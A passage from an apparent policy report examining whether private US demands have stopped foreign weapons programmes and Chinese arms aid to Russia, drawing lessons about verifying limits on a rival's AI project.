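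According to Kissinger's later summary for Nixon, he and Dobrynin met again on 6 and 9 October. On 6 October, Dobrynin replied that the Soviet Union was not building a base and would keep to the 1962 understanding. On 9 October, Kissinger gave him a note setting out what the Americans thought the understanding ruled out. The tender left Cienfuegos the next day. The Pentagon then announced that the Soviet Union was probably not building a submarine base, according to an editor's note in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The Soviet news agency TASS denied that there had ever been a base.

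Cienfuegos fits the theory of face-saving better than the missile crisis does. Moscow could comply by moving a ship, and the Americans helped it deny that it had given anything up. But the leak came before Kissinger's private warning, so Soviet leaders knew the American public was watching. They also gave up much less than in 1962, because the base was unfinished and their submarines could operate without it.

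The settlement was also less complete than it looked. In a later status report, Kissinger told Nixon that a tender was still in Cuban waters and that the buoys, the net and the new buildings ashore remained in place. The tender could service nuclear-powered submarines in the harbour or at sea, with almost the same result. On 3 December, *Cuba* (Robinson, 1970) reported that the tender was moving again, along with a missile frigate and an oiler. Soviet submarines kept visiting Cuba in later years, including one armed with ballistic missiles in 1972. Since Moscow had never admitted to building a base, it had never said what it would stop doing, and the two governments continued to argue about how much servicing a port could provide before it counted as a base.

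## Have private demands ever stopped a weapons programme?

The Soviet Union could settle each Cuban dispute by shipping equipment home, and the United States could watch from the air as it left. A weapons programme is harder to give up and to monitor, because a government can hide its laboratories, materials and trained people or put them back to work later. The same is true of an AI project, so weapons programmes are the closest precedents for a private demand to stop one.

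The outcome has depended a good deal on whether the target needed the sender. A client relies on the sender for protection, arms or money, so the sender can punish it by withholding them. A rival doesn't, so the sender usually has to threaten it with harm. American private demands have not clearly ended any rival's programme. They did end the programme of one client, Taiwan, but only after 12 years and several broken promises.

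### Kennedy and Dimona

In early 1963 American intelligence estimated that a reactor under construction at Dimona, in Israel's Negev desert, could make enough plutonium for one or two nuclear weapons a year. The National Security Archive (2019) has published the letters in which President Kennedy tried to find out whether Israel meant to use it for weapons. On 2 April his ambassador, Walworth Barbour, asked Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion to give American scientists access to the whole site twice a year.

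The timetable had a technical basis. A research reactor needs to discharge its used fuel about every two years, but one making as much weapons-grade plutonium as possible discharges it about every six months. Annual visits, which Ben-Gurion preferred, could miss an entire batch. The previous visit, in September 1962, had lasted 45 minutes, and the State Department also wanted a visit before the reactor started up, because nobody could enter some sections afterwards.

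Ben-Gurion changed the subject, writing to Kennedy about the danger of another Holocaust and asking for a security guarantee. Kennedy refused because a guarantee would have damaged American relations with the Arab states. From May, Kennedy's letters warned that the American commitment to Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona. Ben-Gurion resigned on 16 June, before Barbour could deliver the most detailed of these letters. On 5 July Barbour gave almost the same text to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol.

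Many of Eshkol's advisers read the letter as an ultimatum, but the penalty was fairly vague. Kennedy didn't name any arms sale or aid payment he would stop, and his May letter had described the danger as American public opinion turning against Israel. When Eshkol told Barbour how much the warning had surprised him, Barbour replied that it was only factual. Kennedy also faced an election in 1964 and pressure at home to be friendlier to Israel.

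Eshkol took more than six weeks to answer. He agreed to a visit late that year and to regular visits in principle, but not to two a year. George Ball of the State Department suggested replying as if Eshkol had conceded everything, and Kennedy's reply did not mention the disagreement. Both governments kept the arrangement secret. Eshkol also asked the Americans not to tell Egypt's president, Nasser, because he preferred to keep Nasser unsure whether Israel was working on a bomb. A target can thus have a strategic reason to hide its compliance, besides saving face.

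American scientists visited the reactor six times between 1964 and 1969, when President Nixon ended the inspections. The first team found no sign of weapons work. Its hosts said that the reactor had started up a few weeks earlier, in December 1963. The Hebrew website of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission dates the start to July 1963. If that is right, the reactor was already running while Eshkol was negotiating about a visit before start-up.

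Israel achieved its nuclear breakthrough in the 1960s despite the visits. In early 1963, an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission had foreseen that visitors without the site's internal records could not account for all the nuclear material, and so could not rule out a military use. Kennedy got about one visit a year instead of two, and the first came only after the reactor had started up. Even full compliance might not have prevented a bomb, since he had asked Israel to admit visitors, not to halt the work.

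### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan had a Canadian research reactor of the same model that produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear test in 1974. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) traces the American response through declassified cables. By September 1976, American officials had evidence that Taiwan's Institute for Nuclear Energy Research was secretly seeking reprocessing technology, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Ambassador Leonard Unger demanded that Taiwan do no reprocessing on the island. Taiwan agreed within days, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave Unger the same assurance in person.

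Four months later the State Department learned that the institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing. American experts inspected the institute in January 1977 and concluded that much of its work suited a weapons programme better than a power programme. Soon afterwards an inspector, probably from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), found an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that international safeguards did not cover.

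President Jimmy Carter's new administration then demanded much more. Taiwan was to suspend the reactor, send its plutonium to the United States, end all work leading to weapons-usable material and clear any doubtful research with Washington. Chiang gave in that April. Taiwan cancelled the reprocessing deal, closed a laboratory that could produce small quantities of plutonium and stopped the reactor. All but a few people at the institute were told that the reactor was down for routine maintenance. Kurizaki's theory predicts this kind of face-saving, although here the leaders were hiding their retreat from their own scientists.

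The Americans said little about punishment. In 1973 a visiting team had told the foreign minister that nuclear cooperation would be at risk, and a 1978 law allowed the president to suspend nuclear exports to a country that broke its agreements. They hardly needed to say more, since Taiwan also relied on the United States for its defence against China. In September 1978, after another demand, this time over suspected uranium enrichment, Chiang complained that Washington treated Taiwan in a way few other countries would tolerate, but he complied again. Burr adds that an authoritarian government could make such decisions without regard to public opinion.

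Yet Taiwan's dependence also gave it a reason to want the bomb. Washington was preparing to recognise Beijing, which meant ending its defence treaty with Taipei. In January 1979 the American embassy reported that a senior Taiwanese official had argued at a defence symposium that Taiwan should develop nuclear weapons and not keep the promise too strictly.

The work did continue. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) describes the aim as the ability to build a device within a few months, too fast for Washington or Beijing to intervene. But the CIA had recruited Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director. In January 1988 it took him out of the country because his information was so specific that Taiwan could have identified him. American officials then visited the institute and found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive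 material. They made Taiwan dismantle it and shut down the reactor, and President Lee Teng-hui had to sign a renunciation of weapons research. Cheung, in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, credits Chang's intelligence with leading to the pressure that closed the programme.

The inspections alone had not been enough. A team that visited in May 1979 found the staff highly cooperative and saw nothing suspicious. An informant inside the institute could tell the Americans what to look for, and their right of access let them confirm what he told them. Getting him out first allowed them to act on his evidence without exposing him, but they lost their source.

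### Reagan's enrichment limit for Pakistan

Pakistan also depended on American aid, but in the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan to pass American weapons to the Afghans fighting the Soviet occupation. General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler, could be fairly confident that Washington would put the war first.

President Ronald Reagan had already tried confronting Zia privately. According to Dawn's *US found Zia ul Haq most patriotic liar on nukes*, the envoy Vernon Walters brought Zia a letter from Reagan in June 1982 and told him that the United States had incontrovertible proof of a weapons effort. Zia was courteous, said he knew nothing about it and offered to ask his subordinates. Walters reported that Zia either did not know or was a superb liar.

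In 1984 Zia told the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5%, a level suitable for power reactors. Bombs normally need about 90%. Officials in Washington wanted this promise in writing. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) reconstructs their argument over what to threaten if Zia broke it. The Pentagon preferred to warn of "the gravest impact". Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to say outright that aid would end. He thought Congress would stop the money anyway, so vaguer language would mislead Zia.

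In his letter of 12 September, Reagan only implied the threat. He wrote that enrichment above 5% would have the same implications for the security relationship as other acts he had warned Zia about. Reagan had told Zia in 1982 that Pakistan would lose its aid if it assembled or tested a nuclear device, so Zia could work out what the letter meant. But the draft talking points for the ambassador mentioned no penalty and stressed that Washington remained fully committed to Pakistan. Washington had also just approved a Pakistani request for Sidewinder missiles.

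The talking points included a warning that India would probably attack Pakistan's programme at some point, and an offer of American help in discouraging an attack if Pakistan moved towards accepting safeguards. It is unclear whether the ambassador delivered that part.

News of the letter reached the *Wall Street Journal* in October. Zia's reply of 7 November denied any intention of making a weapon and did not mention the 5% limit. Reagan had not asked for inspectors to check the limit, so Washington had to rely on its own intelligence. In June 1986 Adelman wrote that Zia had "lied to us again" about enrichment, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. A press clipping from a CIA file, reproduced by The Black Vault, reports that Pakistan had reached 93.5% enrichment. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

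Adelman was probably right that a plain threat would have been clearer, but I doubt clarity was the main problem.

Zia could see that ending aid would damage the American war effort in Afghanistan. American officials thought they would suffer a serious defeat whether they accepted the programme or broke with Pakistan over it. The CIA judged in 1985 that Zia and the Pakistani public were deeply committed to a nuclear capability as security against India, according to Business Recorder. The United States cut off most aid only in 1990, the year after Soviet troops left Afghanistan.

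### Sounding out Moscow about China

In July 1963, while Eshkol was considering Kennedy's letter, Kennedy was also worried about China's nuclear programme. The United States had no trade or diplomatic relations with Beijing that he could threaten to withhold, so he tried Moscow. His envoy, Averell Harriman, raised the programme with Khrushchev, who would not even admit that it worried him, according to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

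Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a joint attack in mind or no definite plan at all. Some officials did consider using force, and even arranging an "accidental" bombing with Soviet consent. William Foster, who then headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, later said that Kennedy would have considered politically dangerous moves to make China comply with the new test-ban treaty. Burr and Richelson recount his remarks in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*.

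Meanwhile, a State Department study weakened the case for an attack. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) reports that a White House aide told McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, that there would be less incentive to strike if the study's conclusion was correct. The Pentagon kept planning, but the United States had not attacked by the time China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Washington had not decided what it would do if China refused to stop, and without Soviet help there was little it could threaten in a warning.

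### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then built a huge secret programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal Soviet papers to show what happened when the British and Americans raised his disclosures in private.

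The two countries' ambassadors protested jointly in Moscow on 14 May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw military industry for the Soviet leadership, sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to one another and to Gorbachev as well as to foreigners. A private protest can therefore reveal to a leader something that subordinates have concealed, or at least make them explain.

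That week Secretary of State James Baker handed a short paper on the programme to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in the back of a limousine. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true, but would check. Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush discussed the matter privately in June. In late July officials met in Zaikov's office to draft a reply, and on 1 August Shevardnadze told Baker that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. In January his ministry had suggested a little more openness, but the defence minister had blocked it.

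Hoffman mentions no threatened penalty. Washington needed Gorbachev's cooperation on Germany and other matters, and probably did not want to weaken a leader who was already losing power. After long negotiations, the two governments did obtain visits in January 1991, but their experts came home even more suspicious.

The Soviet Union collapsed that December. In 1992 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, admitted that banned work had continued from 1946 until that March, when a presidential decree stopped it (The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*). In September, American, British and Russian officials met in Moscow and agreed that biological weapons had no place in their armed forces, according to the U.S. State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992).

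A few more visits followed. A British minister told Parliament in 1994 that experts had seen five sites since the agreement, all of them non-military (Hansard (1994)). A later parliamentary answer gave the number as only four (Hansard (1999)). David Kelly, a British expert who took part, thought the process had produced valuable evidence of Soviet violations but had "failed dramatically", because Russia never fully accounted for the old programme or for the work it had inherited and continued. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* quotes both judgements.

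Private pressure led to access and, eventually, an admission. It is harder to credit that pressure with the decree, which a new government issued after the old state had collapsed.

### A private approach that came too late

In early 2024 the United States was preparing to approach Russia about a new weapon for destroying satellites. President Joe Biden had ordered direct diplomatic engagement, but none had taken place when news of the weapon broke, according to Daily Sabah. On 14 February Mike Turner, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, publicly called on Biden to declassify information about an unnamed threat. Press reports soon identified the threat as a Russian nuclear weapon for use in space, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House*.

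The White House confirmed the next day that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but had not deployed it. Officials said the weapon would violate the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit (Kimball (2024), in *U.S. Warns of New Russian ASAT Program*). John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said intelligence officials had thought starting in private might be more effective, and the White House agreed (Los Angeles Times' *Russia has obtained a ‘troubling’ emerging anti-satellite weapon, the White House says* (2024)).

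Private talks went ahead anyway. CIA director William Burns spoke to his Russian counterpart, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken raised the weapon with the Chinese and Indian foreign ministers, CBS News reported. China and India have their own satellites to lose and more influence over Russia than the United States does. But Russia had already publicly dismissed the American claims as malicious and unfounded.

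The disclosure may have done less harm than the White House feared. A government that denies having a project can still drop it quietly, as Moscow did with some of its activity at Cienfuegos. It is not publicly known whether Russia has done the same in this case. As far as the public record shows, the United States stated no penalty and proposed no inspections when it approached Russia, so the approach might have achieved little even if Turner had kept silent.

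### Trump's letter to Khamenei

President Donald Trump's letter to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was no longer very private by the time it arrived. Trump described it in a television interview on 7 March 2025, five days before an Emirati official delivered it, though the text remains unpublished (Davenport (2025), in *Trump Sends Iran Letter Amid Military Threats*). Khamenei responded publicly on 8 March, before he had received the letter, by condemning "bullying governments" that wanted to negotiate, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

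The letter set a two-month deadline for a new nuclear deal, but Axios' sources did not know whether the time ran from delivery or from the start of talks (*Scoop*, 2025). An Iranian deputy foreign minister later said the message was to negotiate or, if talks failed, face war (Iran International's *Trump warned Khamenei of war before June attacks, deputy FM says*, 2025). Trump made the same threat publicly, promising bombing on a scale Iran had never seen (GZERO Media's *Will Trump's Iran strategy actually prevent war*).

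Iran agreed to indirect talks, which began in Oman on 12 April. The two months would have ended in mid-May if counted from delivery, or in mid-June if counted from the first talks. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The threat was therefore real, and it brought Iran to negotiate, but Iran did not give up enrichment in time to avoid the attack.

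The bombing did not settle the matter either. According to the Arms Control Association, the Americans had concentrated on collapsing tunnel entrances at Esfahan. The United States and Israel bombed Iran again in 2026, but in the first four weeks they did not attack the area at Esfahan that probably still held more than 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, or a deeply buried site near Natanz.

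After an ultimatum and two bombing campaigns, the United States still needed inspectors to find out what Iran had. By late June 2026 the two governments had an interim deal, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspectors to visit Iran's enrichment sites (India TV News, *Iran nuclear sites to face UN checks soon*, 2026). Iran still refused to give up enrichment (Liebergen, *Iran's uranium enrichment explained*, 2026), and the two governments were arguing about whether monitors could verify Iranian compliance (Furlong, *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*).

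### Dependence, inspectors and the next step

| Target | Private demand | Penalty | Means of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1963 | Two visits a year to Dimona | American support "jeopardized" | Six visits, 1964–69 | Visits, but also a bomb |
| Taiwan, 1976–88 | End reprocessing and other weapons-related work | Loss of nuclear cooperation; protection at risk by implication | US teams, IAEA, an informant | Programme closed in 1988 |
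| Pakistan, 1984 | Enrich to no more than 5% | Loss of aid, implied | Intelligence only | Limit broken |
| China, 1963 | None known; US sounded out Moscow | None | Intelligence only | Bomb in 1964 |
| Soviet Union and Russia, 1990–94 | Explain the germ-weapons programme and open it to visitors | None known | A defector, a few visits | Admission; incomplete account |
| Russia, 2024 | Abandon the anti-satellite weapon | None known | Intelligence only | Denial; result unknown |
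| Iran, 2025 | A nuclear deal within two months | War | IAEA; access later disputed | Talks, then strikes |

The wording of the threat explains little of this. Iran received the plainest threat and did not comply in time, whereas Taiwan gave in to demands that were much less explicit about punishment. Pakistan's case suggests that vague wording can make a weak threat weaker, but Adelman's preferred wording would not have changed how much Washington needed Zia.

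One-sided dependence mattered more. Taiwan could not easily replace American protection, and Washington was willing to risk Taiwan's anger. Washington had other reasons to avoid a break with Israel and Pakistan, and both governments could see that. Even a dependent state may hold out if it thinks the weapon will protect it better than its patron would, as Ben-Gurion apparently thought.

A credible next step if the demand was refused also helped, but it was not enough with Iran. The United States and Israel were willing to attack, and Iran still chose to risk war rather than accept the terms on offer. In Taiwan the next step was less violent and easier to repeat, since the United States could send another team, make another demand or hold up another export licence.

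Inspectors were most effective when they could return without revealing what they knew and had some independent idea of where to look. In 1976 Chiang offered to pay for American scientists to live and work in Taiwan's nuclear programme. Unger preferred periodic visits, partly because resident experts might suggest distrust of the IAEA. A demand about an AI project would probably need something closer to the resident experts Chiang offered. The Dimona timetable relied on a reactor taking months to produce plutonium, but engineers can copy a trained model or move a training run to another data centre between visits.

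Seven cases are weak evidence, particularly as the United States made the demands in all of them. They also leave out any rival that dropped a programme after a private demand and never admitted it. But they give little reason to expect that a private message would stop a project a rival government considers vital if the sender has no leverage over that government and no way to check compliance.

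## Did private US warnings keep China from arming Russia?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States warned China several times, in private and in public, not to arm the Russian military. China was a rival, but it traded heavily with the West and so had more to lose than the Soviet Union had in the Cuban crises. No public evidence shows that China sent Russia the artillery shells American officials feared it would, but it sold Russia many of the parts and machines that Russia used to make its own weapons.

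### Two warnings in March 2022

On 14 March 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spent seven hours in Rome with Yang Jiechi, a senior Chinese diplomat. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Sullivan had already told CNN that Washington was "communicating directly, privately to Beijing" that there would be consequences for large-scale sanctions evasion or support to make up Russia's losses. The public knew about the warning, but not its contents.

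Reporters had heard that Russia was asking China for military and financial help. At a briefing by the White House (2022), one of them asked whether there was a red line and what kind of support would cross it. The official would not say, and repeated that the United States was talking to China privately and not through the press. But according to Cyprus Mail (2022), the United States also told NATO members and several Asian countries in a diplomatic cable that China had signalled its willingness to aid Russia and would probably deny it.

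Four days later, Biden spoke to President Xi Jinping by video for about two hours. He described the consequences if China gave Russia "material support", but he made no specific requests, according to another briefing by the White House (2022). The official giving the briefing refused to list the possible penalties in public, but Xi could guess at them because Biden described what governments and private companies had already done to Russia.

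### Munich, February 2023

By the following winter Chinese companies had sold Russia flak jackets and helmets. In January 2023 the Biden administration raised such sales with Beijing, partly to find out how much China's leaders knew about them, according to *US warns allies China may increase support for Russia*, a CNN story published by Newshub. American officials thought Beijing wanted to "creep up to the line" of lethal aid without getting caught.

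NATO allies coordinated several closed-door appeals to China, which ended in a formal warning in Munich (The Kyiv Independent's *WSJ* (2023)). Secretary of State Antony Blinken delivered it on 18 February to Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. They met for about an hour at an undisclosed location, and the State Department confirmed the meeting only afterwards, according to Inquirer News' *Blinken warns China’s Wang Yi against aiding Russia with Ukraine invasion* (2023). The timing was bad for persuasion because the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon two weeks earlier that it said was spying, and Wang had just called the shootdown "hysterical".

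The warning stayed private for less than a day. In a television interview broadcast on 19 February, Blinken said the United States had information that China was considering "lethal support" for Russia. When the interviewer asked what that meant, he said it covered everything from ammunition to weapons themselves (CBS News' *Transcript* (2023)).

China's foreign ministry called the claim false the next day and said that China would not accept coercion. DW's *China says US claim it may arm Russia is 'false'* (2023) also reports that Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, had told Wang that arming Russia would be a red line for the EU. According to Borrell, Wang replied that China would not do it and had no plan to.

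American intelligence suggested otherwise. That month, Bertrand and Cohen reported for CNN that China was leaning towards sending drones and ammunition and was discussing price and quantity with Russia, but had not made a final decision. The German magazine Der Spiegel reported that a Chinese company had agreed to send Russia 100 attack drones by April (Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023)).

According to a leaked American intelligence summary dated 23 February, Russia's foreign intelligence service had reported that China's Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, had approved the "incremental provision" of weapons and wanted it kept secret. China planned to disguise military equipment as civilian goods, according to The Day's *Russia says China agreed to secretly provide weapons, leaked documents show* (2023), which reprints the Washington Post's account. But Biden said of the Chinese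 in March, "They haven't yet", and a senior American official told the Post in April that the United States had seen no evidence of any transfer.

In Beijing that June, Blinken said China had assured the United States and other countries that it was not providing, and would not provide, lethal assistance for use in Ukraine. He had seen nothing to contradict this, but he worried about technology from Chinese companies (Kyiv Post). In February he had said there was really no distinction between private companies and the state in China. By making that distinction in June, he could accept Beijing's assurance and still complain about what the companies were selling.

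### From weapons to components

By April 2024 the complaints had shifted to this trade. On 12 April American officials released intelligence that China was helping Russia make drones and exporting machine tools that Russia needed for ballistic missiles. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that the officials hoped European governments would press Beijing, since the German chancellor was about to go there. A senior official said China had been the key factor in reviving Russia's defence industry. Yet China had still not crossed the American red line on weapons and munitions (Fortune, 2024).

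Blinken returned to Beijing later that month. He called China the Russian arms industry's top supplier of machine tools, microelectronics and nitrocellulose, an ingredient of explosives and rocket propellant. Beijing said this was normal trade and that Washington was hypocritical to object while arming Ukraine (Axios' *Blinken meets with Xi, as U.S. objects to China's support of Russia* (2024)). Blinken said that if China did not address the problem, "we will" (The Christian Science Monitor's *Blinken warns China over dual-use sales to Russia*). He declined to tell reporters what that would involve (The Irish Times (2024)).

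On 1 May Washington announced nearly 300 new sanctions against Russia's suppliers and expressed particular concern about those in China (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *U.S. Continues to Degrade Russia’s Military-Industrial Base and Target Third-Country Support*, 2024). One Chinese target had exported propellers, engines and sensors for drones, according to VOA. The list included no Chinese banks.

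Then the distinction between weapons and parts began to break down. In October 2024 the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies over the Garpiya, a long-range attack drone that the U.S. Department of State said was designed and produced in China with Russian defence firms. These were the first American sanctions on Chinese companies for making complete weapons with Russian partners. Officials said China should have known that the Russian partner was a "problematic actor", but they did not accuse Beijing of ordering the work (ABC News' *US imposes sanctions on Chinese companies*).

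### What governments have said since

Western accusations have broadened but still mostly concern things other than finished weapons. Milwaukee Sun's *China supports Russian militarism by stealth* collects several estimates of China's role. China's share of Russia's imports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, rose from 30% in 2021 to 66% in 2023. In 2025 the EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, estimated that China supplied 80% of the components in Russian weapons production. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that more than 90% of Russia's imports of sanctioned technology suitable for weapons came through China.

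These figures measure different things, so they do not form a trend. They are also shares, so China's would have risen after Western suppliers left even if its sales had stayed the same. But nothing in them suggests that the warnings of 2024 ended the trade. At the United Nations in April 2026, the United States was still calling on China to stop.

In June 2026 Kaja Kallas, Borrell's successor, said the EU had verified reports that the Chinese military had trained Russian personnel to fight in Ukraine (Bermingham (2026), *EU says China trained Russian troops as bloc weighs tougher stance*). A month earlier, Reuters had reported that about 200 Russian soldiers had secretly trained in China, mainly with drones, a report China denied (Voergaard (2026), *EU-diplomat med chokmelding om Ukraine*). *Shooting Starlink* (Weiss, Dobrokhotov and Grozev (2026)) described secret forums where the two militaries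 discussed developing weapons together and ways to defeat the Starlink satellite network. Training and joint research could help an army a great deal, but they are different from supplying it with weapons.

In the most telling recent case, a Chinese state-owned company reportedly sent a Russian factory 46 tonnes of material for making carbon fibre in early 2026, presenting it as civilian goods. It was enough for the bodies of about 1,300 attack drones, according to 24 Канал's *Китай таємно передав Росії компоненти для виробництва ударних дронів* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Telegraph. The factory was already under sanctions (Udinmwen (2026), in *China says it didn’t start the war*). The disguise resembles the one in the leaked 2023 summary, except that carbon fibre does have civilian uses.

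### Was China deterred?

The fact that no Chinese shells turned up doesn't by itself show that the warnings worked. China may have planned to send weapons and changed its mind because of the warnings, or it may never have planned to send any. It may also have kept to the wording of the demand while supplying whatever the wording didn't cover.

An example with invented numbers shows how little a lack of weapons shipments proves about whether a warning worked. Suppose there was a 40% chance that China would send weapons if nobody objected, and that a warning would stop it half the time. In 100 such cases, China would hold back anyway in 60, hold back because of the warning in 20, and send weapons in 20. The warning would explain only a quarter of the 80 cases without weapons. If the initial chance were 70%, the warning would explain 54% of the cases without weapons.

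Whether the warnings worked depends largely on how seriously China was considering arming Russia. The leaked summary is the best evidence that it was, but it is third-hand, because Americans overheard Russian spies describing a Chinese decision, and it is unclear from the summary how the Russians knew. The talks about price and quantity also suggest that China was serious, although a government can haggle to put off a partner it does not want to refuse.

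Evidence also suggests that China was reluctant from the start. The day before Biden's call to Xi in 2022, the US Defense Intelligence Agency released an assessment that Beijing was probably unwilling to back Russia fully (Fortune (2022)). American officials told CNN in 2023 that China had so far refused Russian requests for weapons because it did not want to look like a pariah. China might therefore have held back without any private warning. The warnings could still have mattered by making it clear to Beijing that a secret shipment would be exposed.

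Chinese records could settle much of this. The most important detail would be the date of the military commission's approval, if there was one. If the commission approved the weapons before the Munich meeting and China cancelled the approval soon afterwards, the warning probably deterred China. If the approval came after Munich, the warning failed to prevent the decision and at most affected how China carried it out. Minutes from 2022 showing that Xi had ruled out weapons before Biden called would suggest that the warnings were unnecessary.

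Russian purchasing files would help test whether China substituted parts for weapons. They might show that Russia asked for shells, was refused in the spring of 2023 and got more machine tools or explosives ingredients instead. If orders for parts grew steadily from 2022 with no change after Munich, Chinese companies were more likely just replacing Western suppliers.

On present evidence, the threat of Western punishment probably helped keep China from sending Russia ammunition openly or in bulk. The private messages in particular are much harder to credit, because American officials were making nearly the same threat on television. The evidence is stronger that China kept to the wording of the warnings while selling Russia parts, since that trade is well documented. The parts trade does not rule out deterrence, because China could have given up on shells under pressure and sold components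 as the safer alternative.

The different results also fit the view that deterrence is easier than compellence. In February 2023 Washington asked China not to start sending weapons, whereas in April 2024 it asked China to stop a profitable trade that Beijing had publicly defended as normal.

Threats did change some behaviour in the second case. In December 2023 Biden signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign banks. Three of China's largest banks then stopped accepting payments from sanctioned Russian financial institutions, according to the think tank ICAS. The order was public, and the banks could see what would get them punished and how much they stood to lose. Most of the warnings to Beijing, by contrast, came without named consequences.

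### Why Washington went public

Blinken said on television that arming Russia would cause "a serious problem" for the relationship. This committed him to very little, although the usual argument for making a threat public is that it becomes harder for the sender to back down. The disclosure probably did more by giving China more to lose if it sent weapons. If Beijing's plan depended on secrecy, revealing it before anything had shipped took away much of its appeal. CIA director William Burns indicated in another interview a week later that the administration had publicised the intelligence to deter Beijing.

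Publicity also drew other governments into warning China. Blinken said he hoped China would get the message because it was "not only coming from us" (South China Morning Post's *US reiterates claim that China is considering sending Russia military help*). China was trying to improve its relations with Europe, so a warning from Borrell may have worried it more than another from Washington. In April NATO's secretary general said lethal aid would be a "historic mistake" (NATO (2023)). Once Chinese diplomats had denied any plan to arm Russia, both to Borrell and in public, a later shipment would also have exposed them as liars.

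But going public gave Beijing a reason to resist. Its spokesman could present the warning as American bullying, which made it harder for China to comply openly. This probably did little harm here, because China could comply by doing nothing.

Publicity also put Washington's credibility at risk. Jacobin's *The Biden Administration Fed the Press Dubious Intelligence About Russia* (2022) cites NBC News reporting that some of the intelligence released early in the war was weak, including the story that Russia had asked China for military aid. If China never intended to send weapons, Washington's 2023 disclosures amounted to accusing it of something it would not have done, and China might pay less attention next time. A former CIA official told Time that declassification had become a weapon that would be "very dangerous" in the wrong hands.

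Burns and Blinken did not reveal how they knew about China's deliberations, but the leak in April did, by showing Moscow that the United States was intercepting reports from Russian foreign intelligence.

### Drawing a line around dual-use goods

The American and European governments did not all forbid the same thing.

| Warning | What China was not to do |
|---|---|
| Sullivan, March 2022 | Help Russia evade sanctions on a large scale or make up its losses |
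| Biden, March 2022 | Give material support |
| Blinken to Wang, February 2023 | Give material support or help with systematic sanctions evasion |
| Blinken on television, February 2023 | Supply weapons or ammunition |
| Borrell, February 2023 | Supply arms |
| German foreign minister Annalena Baerbock, February 2023 | Supply weapons or dual-use goods |
| Blinken in Beijing, April 2024 | Supply machine tools, microelectronics and other dual-use goods |

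"Material support" could mean almost anything, so Beijing could not easily tell which sales would bring punishment. The demand not to send weapons or ammunition was much clearer, and American officials could say in April 2024 that China had not supplied either. But by then Chinese components had helped to rebuild Russia's arms industry. Machine tools can help to make weapons for years, long after a shipment of shells would have been used up. Washington therefore lost much of what it had wanted to achieve, even though China kept to the clearest version of the demand.

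A warning that focuses on one kind of aid can also seem to permit other kinds. By emphasizing lethal aid so heavily, Washington implied that it would treat everything else less seriously, and for more than a year it largely did. Still, nobody told Beijing that components were acceptable, and the American warnings had mentioned sanctions evasion from the start.

A broader list of forbidden goods would have caused other problems. To comply with Baerbock's version, China would have had to police a huge number of ordinary sales, many of them through middlemen in other countries. Each unpunished sale would have made the threat less believable. Maggard (2026), in *A Marriage of Convenience?*, expects near-term Chinese-Russian cooperation on advanced conventional weapons to consist of manufacturing inputs and components, which are the hardest goods to list.

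Defining the line by who receives the goods may work better. Carbon fibre also goes into bicycles and aircraft, but a shipment to a sanctioned drone factory is hard to explain innocently. The order on banks partly took this approach, and the banks could check whether a Russian institution was on a sanctions list. But a buyer can set up a new company or order through a third country, so the country giving the warning has to keep updating the list and needs good intelligence about where the goods end up.

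A sender would find it even harder to set limits on an AI project, because the same chips and data centre can train a commercial chatbot or a system that designs its own successors. A ban on research "without human direction" could be evaded as the ban on lethal aid was. The laboratory could have an employee approve each step without really reviewing it, and its government could truthfully say that a human was in charge. The sender could instead forbid a particular result, such as a model that trains a better successor, or limit the computing power that the project may use. Either would require inspectors, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is training.

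## Why are intelligence chiefs sent to deliver warnings?

Washington warned China about arming Russia mostly through diplomats and the national security adviser, but it delivered several of its gravest warnings to Russia through the director of the CIA. John Brennan raised election interference with Moscow in 2016. In 2021, William Burns warned Russia against invading Ukraine, and in 2022 he warned it against using nuclear weapons there. In August 2026, according to press reports, John Ratcliffe flew to Moscow to warn against an attack on the Baltic states.

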